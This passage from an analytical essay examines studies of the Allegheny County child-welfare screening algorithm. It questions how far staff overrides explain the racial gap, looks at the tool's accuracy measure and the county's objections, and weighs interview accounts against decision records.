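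The figures are weaker support for this explanation than they look. Staff departed from the tool's hypothetical decision for about 36 per cent of children. Suppose they had reversed its decisions at random at that rate, without looking at a single file. The gap would have shrunk to

$$20 \times (1 - 2 \times 0.36) = 5.6 \text{ points}$$

Disagreement with the tool narrows a gap even when it reflects no insight. Staff could also have come close to the observed nine-point gap by ignoring the tool, since their gap before it was introduced was 11.3 points. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that staff may largely have carried on as before.

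Another problem is that the interviews took place in 2021, after the county had changed the model, whereas the decisions date from 2016 to 2018. The researchers also showed staff figures much like those in the table before asking them how they made fair decisions. Some answers may therefore be explanations that staff worked out on the spot for a result they had just seen.

The tool alone was more accurate than staff, at 51.0 per cent compared with 46.5 per cent. This measure counts a decision to screen in as correct only if the child was removed from home within two years or referred again within two months. A visit that led a family to accept help and avoid both outcomes therefore counts as a mistake. Staff said they were judging whether the child was safe now, so the comparison tests them on a prediction they were not trying to make.

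### The tool was never meant to decide alone

County officials objected to the comparison itself. In *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WHYY, they called the research "hypothetical" and said that staff can always override the tool.

They are right that nobody proposed screening in every child with a score of 15 or more. Only a score of 18 or above carried a default, so the 20-point gap does not describe anything the county did. Knowing what staff discretion prevents is still useful, because an agency short of money might be tempted to do without it. Cheng and colleagues chose the comparison partly because critics had raised that fear.

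The officials' second point is harder to accept as it stands. Supervisors do have the right to override the tool, but some interviewees felt that doing so too often would count against them. A county that relies on overrides as its safeguard has to make sure staff feel free to make them.

### What people say and what the records show

Allegheny's staff mostly described the score as one piece of information among many, and several said it was not the starting point for their decisions. Yet De-Arteaga and colleagues' comparison suggests that staff became more likely to investigate high-risk referrals after the tool came into use. Staff may still have been sincere, because a screener sees each referral only once, with its score, and can't observe what she would have decided without it.

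This problem is worst for people who have never done the job without a score, which was true of four of the nine screeners interviewed. Cheng and Chouldechova found that newer screeners' decisions followed the score more closely. But the two interview papers don't report newer and older staff separately, partly to protect their anonymity, so they can't show whether newer staff knew that they relied on the score more.

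Staff accounts and records also differ on how a tool's influence changes over time. Allegheny's staff believed they had come to disagree with the tool less. In the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, the score's effect on decisions faded. Both could be true, because Allegheny had a default and monthly meetings about overrides, while teams in the other county were free to ignore the score.

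Interviews are more useful than recorded meetings for learning why people follow a score. Only a supervisor can say whether she left a high-risk default in place because she trusted the score, already agreed with it or wanted to avoid an argument. She is more likely to give her real reason to a researcher who promises anonymity than on a form her managers will read.
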